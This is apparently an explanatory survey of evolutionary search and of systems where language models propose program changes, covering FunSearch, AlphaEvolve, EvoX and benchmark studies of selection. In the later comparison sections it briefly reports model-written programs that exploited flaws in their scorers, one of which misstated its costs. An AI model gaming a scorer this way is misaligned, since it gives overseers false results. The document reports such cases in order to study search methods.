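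Losing variety matters when the current leader is only a local optimum. In the worked example, x + 2 led the first generation with a total error of 7. No other straight line has a smaller error on those five points, so changing its numbers cannot improve it. If the search had bred only from x + 2, it would have needed a mutation to introduce a squared term. The squared term in the final answer came from x² + 3, which had a worse score of 10 and survived because the search kept two parents. *Premature convergence* occurs when a whole population settles on a mediocre solution. Crossover then no longer helps, since combining two copies of the same candidate usually produces nothing new.

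Goldberg and Deb describe a related loss, in which a candidate with one excellent part spreads quickly and brings its mediocre parts along, so better versions of those parts disappear from the population. Mutation can restore a single missing part fairly soon, but the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of parts that have to appear together.

Very weak selection is risky too. Even when every candidate has an equal chance, 37% of them leave no children, through bad luck. Gulayeva and colleagues warn that such random loss can make a population converge early on a solution whose spread had little to do with its score. The best setting depends on the problem. *From Cells to Islands* (2008) recommends low selection pressure when there are many local optima and high pressure when there is no danger of getting stuck. Larger populations also help but require more testing. Goldberg and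 Deb see some sense in starting with low pressure and raising it gradually.

### Islands and species

Another remedy is to limit which candidates compete with each other. An *island* model splits the population into several smaller ones:

1. Each island runs its own loop of testing, selection and change.
2. After a set number of generations, a few candidates migrate to a neighbouring island and replace some of the candidates there.
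3. The islands go back to working separately until the next migration.

A mediocre candidate with the best score on its island can take over that island in a few generations, but it can spread to the others only by migration. Meanwhile, a different approach may evolve on another island.

Migration adds selection pressure if the islands send their best candidates and replace their worst. According to Cantú-Paz's formulas, if each island receives the best 10% of one neighbour's population in every generation and replaces its own worst 10%, migration adds a selection intensity of about 0.35. That is more than half the intensity of a two-way tournament. Choosing both the migrants and the candidates they replace at random adds none. Goldberg and Deb also doubt that islands are a general solution, because exchanging candidates helps only if crossover can cut out the good parts of two candidates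 and join them.

*From Cells to Islands* studies a finer division, a grid of 32 by 32 cells with one candidate in each. Candidates compete only with their neighbours, so a good one spreads from cell to cell. Favouring neighbours in the same row over those in the same column, or the reverse, slowed this spread. Strengthening the bias slowed it further, gradually at first and then steeply as the rows or columns became almost separate.

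Speciation, as in NEAT, protects variety by grouping candidates by similarity instead of location. If one species has 20 candidates that each score 10 and another has 10 that each score 5, dividing each score by species size gives every candidate 0.5, so fitness-proportional selection favours neither species. The weaker species keeps its third of the population, whereas ordinary selection would eliminate it. The designers must decide what counts as similar, and a poor choice can protect differences that don't matter.

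### Novelty search

These remedies still reward progress towards the goal, which can be a mistake if raising the score leads the search away from a solution. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this in 2011 with a simulated robot in a maze. The obvious score is how close the robot ends up to the exit in a straight line. Their hard maze has dead ends near the exit, and the correct route first leads away from the exit. A robot that starts along this route therefore scores worse than one stuck in a dead end. Researchers call such a score *deceptive*.

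*Novelty search* ignores the distance to the exit when it chooses parents:

1. Each candidate, a neural network, steers the robot for a fixed time, and the computer records where the robot stops.
2. The computer compares that place with the places where other robots in the population stopped, and with an archive of earlier stopping places.
3. The novelty score is the average distance to the nearest of these places, 15 of them in this experiment.
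4. Selection favours high novelty, and sufficiently new stopping places enter the archive.

Once many robots have stopped in a dead end, new ones that stop there score low. Selection then favours robots that end up elsewhere, and some of these eventually reach the exit.

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on the hard maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. Novelty search solved it in 39 runs, after about 35,000 evaluations on average. Selection by distance to the exit solved it in 3 runs, and random selection in 4. On an easier maze, novelty search and selection by distance both solved it in every run, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations and selection by distance about 56,000.

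The distance score was therefore no better than chance on the hard maze. Novelty search succeeded partly because the maze was closed, which limited the places where a robot could stop. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze to the outside, novelty search lost most of its advantage because robots could keep finding new places by wandering away. The method also needs a description of behaviour that is relevant to the task. A robot's stopping place works well for a maze, but the choice is much less obvious for most programs.

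### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keeps the variety of novelty search but still uses the fitness score. It divides possible behaviours into a grid of cells and keeps the best candidate found so far in each cell. A candidate competes for its place only against others in the same cell.

Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026), in *KernelFoundry*, use it to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor. A language model writes the changes. Their grid has three dimensions with four levels each, which makes 64 cells. The dimensions are how a kernel uses memory, how far it departs from the original algorithm, and how its parallel parts coordinate. Each round has four steps:

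1. The system picks one or more parent kernels from the occupied cells.
2. The language model writes a changed version.
3. The tester compiles it, checks its output and measures its speed. A separate program finds its cell by looking for known patterns in the code.
4. The new kernel enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the kernel already there. Otherwise the system discards it.

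A kernel that fails to compile scores 0, and one that compiles but gives wrong results scores 0.1. Correct kernels score from 0.5 to 1, reaching 1 at a target speed that is normally twice that of the standard PyTorch version. Suppose the archive holds a kernel that runs 1.5 times as fast as the standard version, for a score of 0.875. A new kernel that runs only 1.1 times as fast as the standard version scores 0.775. It would lose a direct comparison, but it stays in the archive if it is the first to use a certain memory layout, and a later change to that layout may make it the fastest.

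The designers still control selection pressure through how they choose parents. Wiedemann and colleagues mix four rules: random choice among occupied cells, choice weighted by score, preference for cells that seem likely to improve, and islands with occasional migration. They argue that the archive cannot collapse into a single type because the cells evolve independently. It can still stagnate if the language model keeps writing similar kernels.

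### What the kernel systems show

Wiedemann and colleagues compared their system with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on 20 tasks. After 10 rounds, their kernels ran 2.06 times as fast as the standard versions on average, against 1.48 times for OpenEvolve. After 40 rounds, the gap had narrowed to 2.73 against 2.54. Their system also evolves its prompts and tunes numerical settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the grid's contribution. OpenEvolve also promotes diversity in its search. *Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026) builds on OpenEvolve with an archive sorted by kernel complexity and overall score, and each prompt includes some of the best programs and some chosen for variety.

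Du and colleagues found measurement noise to be a serious problem. A noisy timing can eliminate a good kernel or preserve a poor one, and these mistakes build up over generations. In MAP-Elites, a kernel with a lucky score can hold its cell until another kernel beats that score. Du and colleagues repeated each measurement, removed outliers and stabilised the timing process, which reduced the variation to within 1%. For tournaments, Miller and Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* had already presented a model that predicts how long noise delays convergence.

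*KernelBrain* (Che and Peng, 2026) argues that breeding repeatedly from a small elite makes kernel searches unstable. A one-line change can make a fast kernel slow or stop it from compiling, so a strong parent may have very poor children. Failed versions can enter the language model's prompt and affect later changes. In the first round of experiments, the best candidate scored 30.9 times as high as the worst for one attention operation, but only about 1.3 times as high for softmax. Between 0% and 52% of first-round candidates failed their tests, depending on the operation.

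Their system starts with 20 to 30 candidates based on different optimisation ideas, tests them all quickly, and spends more time measuring the few that do well. On a matrix-vector task, 7 of the first 21 candidates, including the original kernel, reached the second stage and 3 reached the last. This selection is also strong, but it follows a broad start. Across six operations, the system matched or beat KernelAgent, which uses fewer candidates over more rounds, and took 17–48% less time on five of them.

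The evidence against small elites is still indirect. Che and Peng did not vary the size of the elite while keeping everything else fixed, and the two systems also differ in their prompts and testing schedules. The wide spread in the first round shows that small changes to a kernel can have large effects, which makes relying on one or two parents risky, but it doesn't show how many parents would be enough.

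## How does the search work when a language model writes the changes?

*Language-model-driven search* keeps the loop of testing and selection but replaces the random builder with a language model, which reads earlier programs and writes a new one. In genetic programming, the designers must list the permitted changes in advance, and the builder picks among them at random. A language model has learned from large amounts of human code, so its changes are informed guesses. In the worked example from the first section, a model given the five measurements and the errors of x + 2 would probably try a quadratic formula straight away.

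Far fewer of a language model's candidates are broken, although up to half of the first round still failed in the kernel experiments described earlier. But each candidate takes much more compute to produce, because a large model has to write it.

A language model's tendencies, as well as its knowledge, affect the changes it writes. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, who built the first of these systems to improve on known results for open mathematical problems, noticed that it favoured short, symmetrical programs. They attribute this partly to the model's training on code written by people. This preference helps when good solutions are regular, but it could slow the search when the best solution is unlike anything a programmer would write.

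### FunSearch

That system was FunSearch. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit being 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists have digits that add up to 0, 3 or 6 in every position. For n = 2, the lists 00, 11 and 22 cannot all belong, because both positions add up to 3. The goal is to find the largest cap set for each n, and mathematicians knew the exact answer only up to n = 6.

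The researchers wrote a fixed program skeleton that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. Only the function that calculates the priority evolved, starting from one that gave every list the same value. If the skeleton takes lists with equal priority in numerical order, that starting function produces all the lists made of 0s and 1s, which is 256 lists for n = 8.

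Each cycle had four steps:

1. The computer picked an island at random and two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It put both into a prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the better one second, and added the first line of an empty version 2.
3. The language model wrote the rest of version 2.
4. The tester ran the new program. It discarded programs that crashed, ran too long or gave invalid output, and stored the others on the same island.

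The model was given two parent programs, so it could combine them as well as change one. Every four hours, the system cleared the worse half of the islands and restarted each of those with the best program from a surviving island.

Within each island, the computer grouped programs whose scores matched on every input, then chose a group with a probability proportional to e^(score/T). A group that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. T fell gradually as programs accumulated, then jumped back to its starting value, so selection repeatedly grew stricter and then loosened.

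With about a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists for n = 8, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. On a related problem, the search raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with n, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in it and restricted the search to symmetrical solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The upper bound was 2.756, so most of the gap between the bounds remained.

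FunSearch also evolved a rule for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. The search used only small, generated problems, but the evolved rule also used fewer bins than the usual "best fit" rule on much larger problems. On the standard benchmark set with the smallest problems, the evolved rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.81% for best fit. On the set with the largest problems, it used 2.47% more, compared with 4.94% for best fit.

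### One full cycle of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind presented a successor in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one Python function of up to 10–20 lines | whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Testing one candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors or accelerator chips |
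| Scores | one | one or several |
| Larger language models | no benefit | better results |

The white paper illustrates the cycle with a program that trains an image classifier:

1. The user marks the code that may change by placing a comment line before and after it. The rest of the file stays fixed. The user also writes a function that scores a program, and supplies a first version that runs, however crude it is.
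2. The program database selects a parent to improve and several other programs as inspiration.
3. The system assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, the instructions and any background the user provides, such as equations or research papers. In the example, an earlier program has an accuracy of 79.6% and the parent has 86.2%.
4. The language model proposes an edit. It quotes the exact lines to remove and gives the lines that replace them. In the example, it increases the network from three blocks of layers to six and adds a penalty on large weights.
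5. The system applies the edit and tests the child in stages. A small trial removes faulty programs, and only those that do well go on to harder tests.
6. The child enters the database with its scores and output, and may become a parent or an inspiration later. The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites and islands.

The first version used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash for most proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. A language model also suggested improvements to the instructions, which evolved in a separate database.

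Staged testing saves a lot of computing because a full test can take around 100 processor-hours. Suppose a trial that takes one processor-hour eliminates 90% of candidates. Testing 1,000 candidates then takes 1,000 processor-hours for the trials and 10,000 for the full tests, instead of 100,000. However, staged testing also eliminates programs that do badly at first but would have done well on the harder cases.

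### The 48-multiplication method

The ordinary way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as four 2×2 blocks, so using his method once on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Larger matrices also divide into blocks, so the saving grows with the size of the matrix. The work for n×n matrices grows as n^2.807 with Strassen's method and as n^2.792 with the new one.

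The candidates in this search were programs that look for matrix multiplication formulas by gradient descent. Each program's score depended on the fewest multiplications its formulas needed and how often it reached that number. The winning program differed from the simple starting version by 15 mutations, which changed the optimizer, the starting values and the error function, among other things. To rule out numerical error, the tester rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number, so a formula had to give the matrix product exactly, which anyone can verify by multiplying it out.

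The record is narrower than it may sound. A MaplePrimes forum post, *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, points out that a trick published by Shmuel Winograd in 1968 already multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. It uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The products x₁x₂ and y₁y₂ each depend on only one of the two matrices, so the method calculates them once and reuses them. Calculating them takes 16 multiplications, and each of the 16 entries of the result takes two more, for a total of 48. But the identity requires x₂y₂ to equal y₂x₂, which is generally not true when x₂ and y₂ are matrices, so the method works when the entries are numbers but fails when they are blocks (smaller matrices). AlphaEvolve's method does not have this restriction.

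*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) converts the AlphaEvolve method into one that uses only rational coefficients, and cites an earlier announcement of a similar result. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists 48 as the lowest known number of multiplications and finding a method with 47 as an unsolved problem.

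Theory has moved much further for very large matrices. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) cites an August 2026 paper that used AlphaEvolve to improve the best known exponent, and an October result from OpenAI that lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. In November, OpenAI released a manuscript, written mainly by an unreleased model, with an argument that no method can do better than 9/4. According to a report in Chinese, 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), OpenAI regards such manuscripts as raw research data, not finished papers. If the argument is correct, multiplying n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 4 that is only 12, so whether 47 are enough remains open either way.

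### Other results and how Google checked them

Novikov and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, it found a way to arrange 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Many of the other gains were also small. For example, it lowered an upper bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

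The engineering results needed different checks, because a faster program is of little use if it gives wrong answers or is fast only on the cases used in the search.

| Task | Gain | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | simulation on recent workloads that the search had not used, then measurements after deployment |
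| Matrix multiplication for training Gemini | 23% faster on average, which cuts training time by 1% | half of the real matrix shapes guided the search and the other half tested the result |
| Attention, a central calculation in language models | 32% faster | comparison with the original on random inputs, then confirmation by experts for all inputs |
| Arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | removes unnecessary bits | validation by the chip's designers |

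The scheduling rule gives each machine a priority of −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that a job would use and m is the share of its free memory. A machine on which the job would take 20% of each gets −2.4. One on which it would take 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory gets a lower priority, −5.25. The rule therefore avoids filling a machine's memory while its processors are unused. It only ranks machines that the existing scheduler has found suitable, so it cannot send a job to a machine that is unable to run it. The rule had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

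The gain appeared in simulation, on held-out workloads and in real use, which is strong evidence of transfer. The circuit result is more modest, because software used later in the design process found the same improvement independently.

### What later systems changed

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is designed to need fewer samples. It compares each proposed program with those already in the population and rejects near-copies before testing them. It also tracks which of several language models has recently produced the largest improvements and calls that one more often, while still using the others. On a circle-packing problem that AlphaEvolve had also attempted, ShinkaEvolve reached a record result with about 150 samples.

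Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, point out that these systems still fix many of their search settings in advance, such as how often to refine the best programs. EvoX evolves the search strategy too. A strategy determines which parent to use, which other programs to show the model, and whether to ask for a small refinement, a new structure or any change at all. After a set number of candidates, the system gives the strategy a score:

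strategy score = gain in best fitness × log(1 + starting fitness) / √(number of candidates)

Because of the logarithm, the same gain counts for more from a higher starting point. A gain of 2 from a start of 20 counts 2.8 times as much as a gain of 2 from a start of 2. If the gain falls below a threshold, a language model writes a new strategy based on the earlier ones, their scores and a summary of the population. The candidates stay in the database.

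Liu and colleagues compared EvoX with other open systems, each limited to 100 rounds. Three of the tasks came from research on computer systems:

| Task | Best human design | Best other open system | EvoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing models on GPUs (higher is better) | 21.89 | 26.26 | 30.52 |
| Scheduling database transactions (higher is better) | 2,724.8 | 4,329 | 4,347.8 |
| Transferring data between clouds (lower is better) | 626.24 | 645.72 | 623.69 |

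The benefit of an evolving strategy varies a lot between tasks. On GPU placement, small refinements of one rule soon stopped helping, and progress required treating the task as a packing problem. On transaction scheduling, nearly all of the gain over the human design was possible without EvoX. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is weaker because it uses published results instead of new runs. For circle packing, the table in *EvoX* gives 2.635 for AlphaEvolve and 2.636 for EvoX, but Novikov and colleagues reported 2.6358, so the difference may only be due to rounding.

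Other systems train the language model during the search. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep the model's weights fixed, so it gets information about the problem only through its prompts. According to Liu and colleagues, SOAR alternates between searching and fine-tuning the model, while ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover train it with reinforcement learning. The tester's scores then affect the builder's weights as well as the choice of parents. TTT-Discover has improved on AlphaEvolve's bound for the Erdős problem. The training could also lead the model to keep proposing one kind of solution, much as strong selection reduces the variety in a population.

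### Commercial release and systems research

Google Cloud opened a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, later updated). Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* says that the service provides the language models, the program database and the prompts, while customers are responsible for the tester. Customers also supply a baseline algorithm and run the candidates themselves, according to *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available* (Mitchell, 2026). They can choose the mix of models and whether the builder sees the whole program or only the marked block. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* advises keeping background material below 200,000 tokens (word fragments) because longer material makes the proposed changes worse.

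Research on computer systems suits this kind of search because a simulator or timer can often score a program within minutes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it. Only programs that compile, give correct results and rank near the top return to the program database. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system reduced the extra data written by Google's Spanner database by 20%. It also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for deciding what to remove from a cache at Google, a job that had taken people months.

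According to the same announcement, AlphaEvolve doubled the training speed of a large model at the payments company Klarna and improved delivery routes at FM Logistic by 10.4%. The announcement doesn't describe how the companies tested these gains, so the figures are less informative than the 2025 scheduling result.

### What people still have to do

People choose the problem that the loop works on. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems that AlphaEvolve improved on in 2025 and advised on how to formulate them. Turning a goal into a score can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

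*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) is a mathematician's account of using AlphaEvolve on three open problems. Before each run, Bérczi fixed a set of test cases and a scoring program, and AlphaEvolve could change only the code that proposed solutions. He ran about ten experiments per problem, each lasting from a few hours to two days, and revised the tests and closed loopholes between experiments. Language models in the AlphaEvolve interface helped him draft the scoring programs, but the loop never changed them because, he writes, changing the tester "changes the meaning of the experiment".

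Bérczi's scores also had to reward partial success. One of the problems, Rota's basis conjecture, concerns rearranging sets of vectors in a grid so that every column meets a certain condition. Complete solutions were rare, so he gave credit for each valid column. FunSearch also needs scores that reward partial success, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving because it is unclear how to score a partly correct proof.

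Passing every test case does not prove a general statement. Bérczi tested Rota's conjecture only on small cases, with at most 13 vectors in each set, and he presents his results as new conjectures for mathematicians to prove. A single example can prove that something exists, so the method with 48 multiplications needed no further argument. But failing to find a method with 47, even after many searches, would not prove that there isn't one.

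## How much of the result comes from the evolutionary search itself?

A good final program may owe its quality to selection over many generations, to an approach the language model learned in training, or to experts who framed the problem so that good solutions are easy to find. Luck also plays a part, since the best of thousands of programs can be good even if none of them builds on earlier ones. Researchers can separate the effect of selection from the other sources by removing it, keeping the model, task and budget the same, and measuring how much worse the result gets.

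### Sampling without selection

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had attempted. In *independent sampling*, the language model writes each program from scratch, and the best one is kept at the end. *Conditioned sampling* works in batches of 20. The prompt for each new program includes three programs from the previous batch, drawn at random from those that ran without errors. New programs can therefore build on earlier ones, but a better score doesn't make a program more likely to be drawn.

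Each method had $20 per problem and similar minimal instructions. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. The table shows five of the nine, with AlphaEvolve's results for reference.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting 26 circles in a square, sum of radii (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
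| Heilbronn problem (higher is better) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

The Heilbronn problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

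At this budget, selecting candidates by score seems to add little beyond what the model's knowledge and many tries already achieve. However, Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so one lucky or unlucky run could change the count. The budget was also small, and on the sphere problem all three methods finished far below AlphaEvolve, which probably had much more money to spend.

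They also tried ten machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours and one GPU for each, and compared both simple methods with AIDE, a search system designed for such competitions. Conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE in six competitions, and independent sampling did so in three. Conditioned sampling reached at least the silver-medal score in five competitions, compared with three for AIDE. Neither simple method needed to select programs by score, but both needed an extra step in which the model used feedback from failed runs to fix its own errors, because programs written from scratch almost never ran at first.

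### What the experts contribute

On the uncertainty inequality, all three methods reached the same value, 0.3482, on the same $20 budget. A candidate for this problem is a set of weights for adding up fixed curves, and the resulting function gives an upper bound on an unknown constant. AlphaEvolve's version used four curves, and its search lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues ran the three methods on a version that allowed eight curves and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors.

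The new formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had. None of the searches could have made this change, because the formulation is part of the tester. This is only one problem, but it shows that several methods can agree on a value that isn't the best possible.

The instructions and the starting program also affect the result. Independent sampling improved from 2.632 to 2.63598 on the circle problem when the prompt included a function that calculates the largest possible radii for given circle centres. But this kind of help can also make results worse. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 in all three runs that started from a nearly empty program, but in only one of the three that started from a program that arranged the circles in rings.

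Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) had a similar difficulty in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, on a problem about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers. Their starting program searched for sets of numbers below 250, while the best known sets contain numbers in the millions. Every method they tried stopped at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. A later run reached 99%, with a different model, no starting program and a hint about the size of the sets. Because they changed all three at once, the run doesn't show how much the hint alone helped.

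### Counting the cost of each attempt

Most studies give evolution and independent sampling the same number of programs. This favours evolution, which uses more tokens per program because its prompts include earlier programs, while a request for an independent sample contains only the task. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in 600 runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. These systems used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens for each new program, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. On average, sampling could make 5.7 attempts with the tokens used for one evolutionary step.

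They then gave both sides the same number of tokens and removed programs that had exploited flaws in the scoring. The table shows how far the best evolved program was ahead of the best independent sample. Each range covers the three systems.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 23–28% | 17–26% | – |
| Circle packing | 1–4% | 1–7% | – |
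| Transferring data between clouds | −1% to 5% | – | 53–59% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2–4% | – | 15–25% |
| Placing models on GPUs | under 1% | – | 6–15% |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and system. The lead was already that small in 11 of the 15 when the comparison used equal numbers of programs, and counting tokens instead only reduced the average lead from 9% to 7%. The figures from Oved and colleagues therefore support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the advantage of evolutionary search often results from how the search budget is counted. On the task most affected, removing programs that exploited the scoring made a much larger difference than counting tokens.

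A small percentage can also be important. AlphaEvolve's circle packing beat the earlier record of 2.634 by 0.07%, so a 4% lead on this problem is more than 50 times that improvement. Someone who wants a new record would find evolution well worth using here, while the same lead in scheduling would only make the schedule 4% faster.

The last column of the table is the best evidence for evolution. On the data transfer task, evolution was barely ahead of sampling with GPT-5 mini but more than 50% ahead with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The value of selection depends on the model as well as the task, and results from these small 2025 models may not hold for stronger ones. The GPT-5 mini margins probably understate evolution's advantage, because on most tasks sampling had almost stopped improving by the end of the comparison while the evolved programs were still getting better.

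### Luck and the number of runs

Comparing evolutionary systems is also difficult because results vary widely from run to run. Suppose system A always scores 10, while system B scores 6 in 90% of runs and 15 in the other 10%. A wins 90% of single-run comparisons, but if each system gets 40 runs and keeps its best result, B wins 98.5% of the time.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found such reversals in practice. They ran the same three systems 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per run, and calculated the expected best score for any number of runs. The table shows results for two of the tasks, with scores multiplied by 1,000 for data transfer and by 100 for the Heilbronn problem.

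| System | Data transfer, 1 run | Data transfer, best of 40 | Heilbronn, 1 run | Heilbronn, best of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) | 3.04 (first) | 3.50 (second) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) | 2.93 (third) | 3.39 (third) |
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) | 2.96 (second) | 3.52 (first) |

The data transfer reversal is larger, but part of it may not be real, because Oved and colleagues found in their later token study that EvoX's top program for this task misstated its costs. The top two systems also change places on the Heilbronn problem, where the scorer checks the output properly, but the margin is small.

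The best way to divide a budget into runs also depends on the system. With a budget of about 800 programs for GPU placement, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds. A study that fixes run length in advance may therefore favour one system by accident.

Rare successes are easy to miss with only a few runs. FunSearch reached the record on cap sets in 4 of 140 runs. At that rate, five runs would all miss the record 87% of the time, and researchers might conclude that the method doesn't work.

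### Simple selection against elaborate selection

The simplest way to add selection is to keep the best program so far and repeatedly ask the model to edit it. Beck and colleagues call this hill sampling. In their main version, the model writes 512 edits of the current best program in each round, and the best edit replaces it if its score is at least as high. Hill sampling uses no islands, archive or crossover. They compared hill sampling with repeated sampling, in which the model always edits the original program.

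On circle packing, hill sampling was clearly better. It beat AlphaEvolve's result very slightly after 14 rounds, which took less than five hours on eight GPUs. On the Erdős problem described earlier, it lowered the bound to 0.38090, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.38092. Repeated sampling did well on that problem on average, but none of its runs matched hill sampling's best. On the problem about sets of numbers, the methods did not differ significantly.

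Beck and colleagues then added more features to the search on the Erdős problem, including several parents, deliberately varied parents, separate subpopulations and feedback from running the code. None of them produced a significant gain. They also changed the model's weights with evolution strategies. On circle packing, this raised the programs' average score but lowered the best score, which is what matters in a search for a record. Each method had only three runs, so a modest benefit from any of these additions could have gone unnoticed.

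Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with much more data in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They compared 30 sets of search rules on three mathematical problems with four language models, using more than 3.1 million generated programs. As before, the baseline always edited the best program so far. They ran it 30 or 100 times for each combination of model and problem.

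The strongest alternative differed from the baseline only in choosing a random earlier program as the parent 20% of the time. It beat the baseline on most of the 12 combinations in 91% of resampled comparisons. But the study included 30 sets of rules, so one of them could do this well by luck, and the result was no longer significant after correcting for that. The full OpenEvolve design, with islands and a MAP-Elites archive, ranked lowest and won only 3% of these comparisons.

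This is good evidence that elaborate selection rules have no general advantage over simple ones, at least on problems of this kind. The baseline itself selects as strictly as possible, so the result isn't evidence against selection. It also doesn't show that all the rules are equally good, since each alternative had only five runs per combination, and some did much better on particular problems.

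Gupta and colleagues got a better result by applying selection to whole runs. They simulated a policy that starts 12 runs with different rules and keeps the best 5 after a quarter of the planned length, the best 2 after half and the best 1 after three quarters. This takes as much compute as five complete runs. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five complete runs of the baseline. The policy works because scores halfway through a run predict the final scores well.

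### A task where selection clearly helps

In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity. Four services have guaranteed speeds, and ordinary traffic gets the remaining capacity. The network can never meet all four guarantees at once, and each service's signal fades at different times, so the program has to keep deciding which guarantees to meet.

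Each method had ten runs of 64 attempts. In each run, prompting alone produced 64 independent programs. Evolution from scratch started with 16 programs, then went through 12 rounds of four edits, with parents chosen from the best four programs. The held-out test used 200 simulated signal records. On the scale below, 0% is the score of a simple fixed rule, and 100% is the score of a controller that knows the true current signal.

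| Method | Average score on the held-out test |
|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 16.3% |
| Evolution from scratch | 32.1% |
| Evolution starting from the simple fixed rule | 51.0% |
| Rule written by an expert, with no search | 58.9% |
| Evolution starting from the expert's rule | 64.9% |

Selection doubled the gain achieved by prompting alone, and the improvement transferred to new signal records. The size of the effect is uncertain because runs of the same method varied a lot. The comparison is also based on the number of programs, not tokens. However, more samples might not have helped prompting much, since it improved little after its first few programs.

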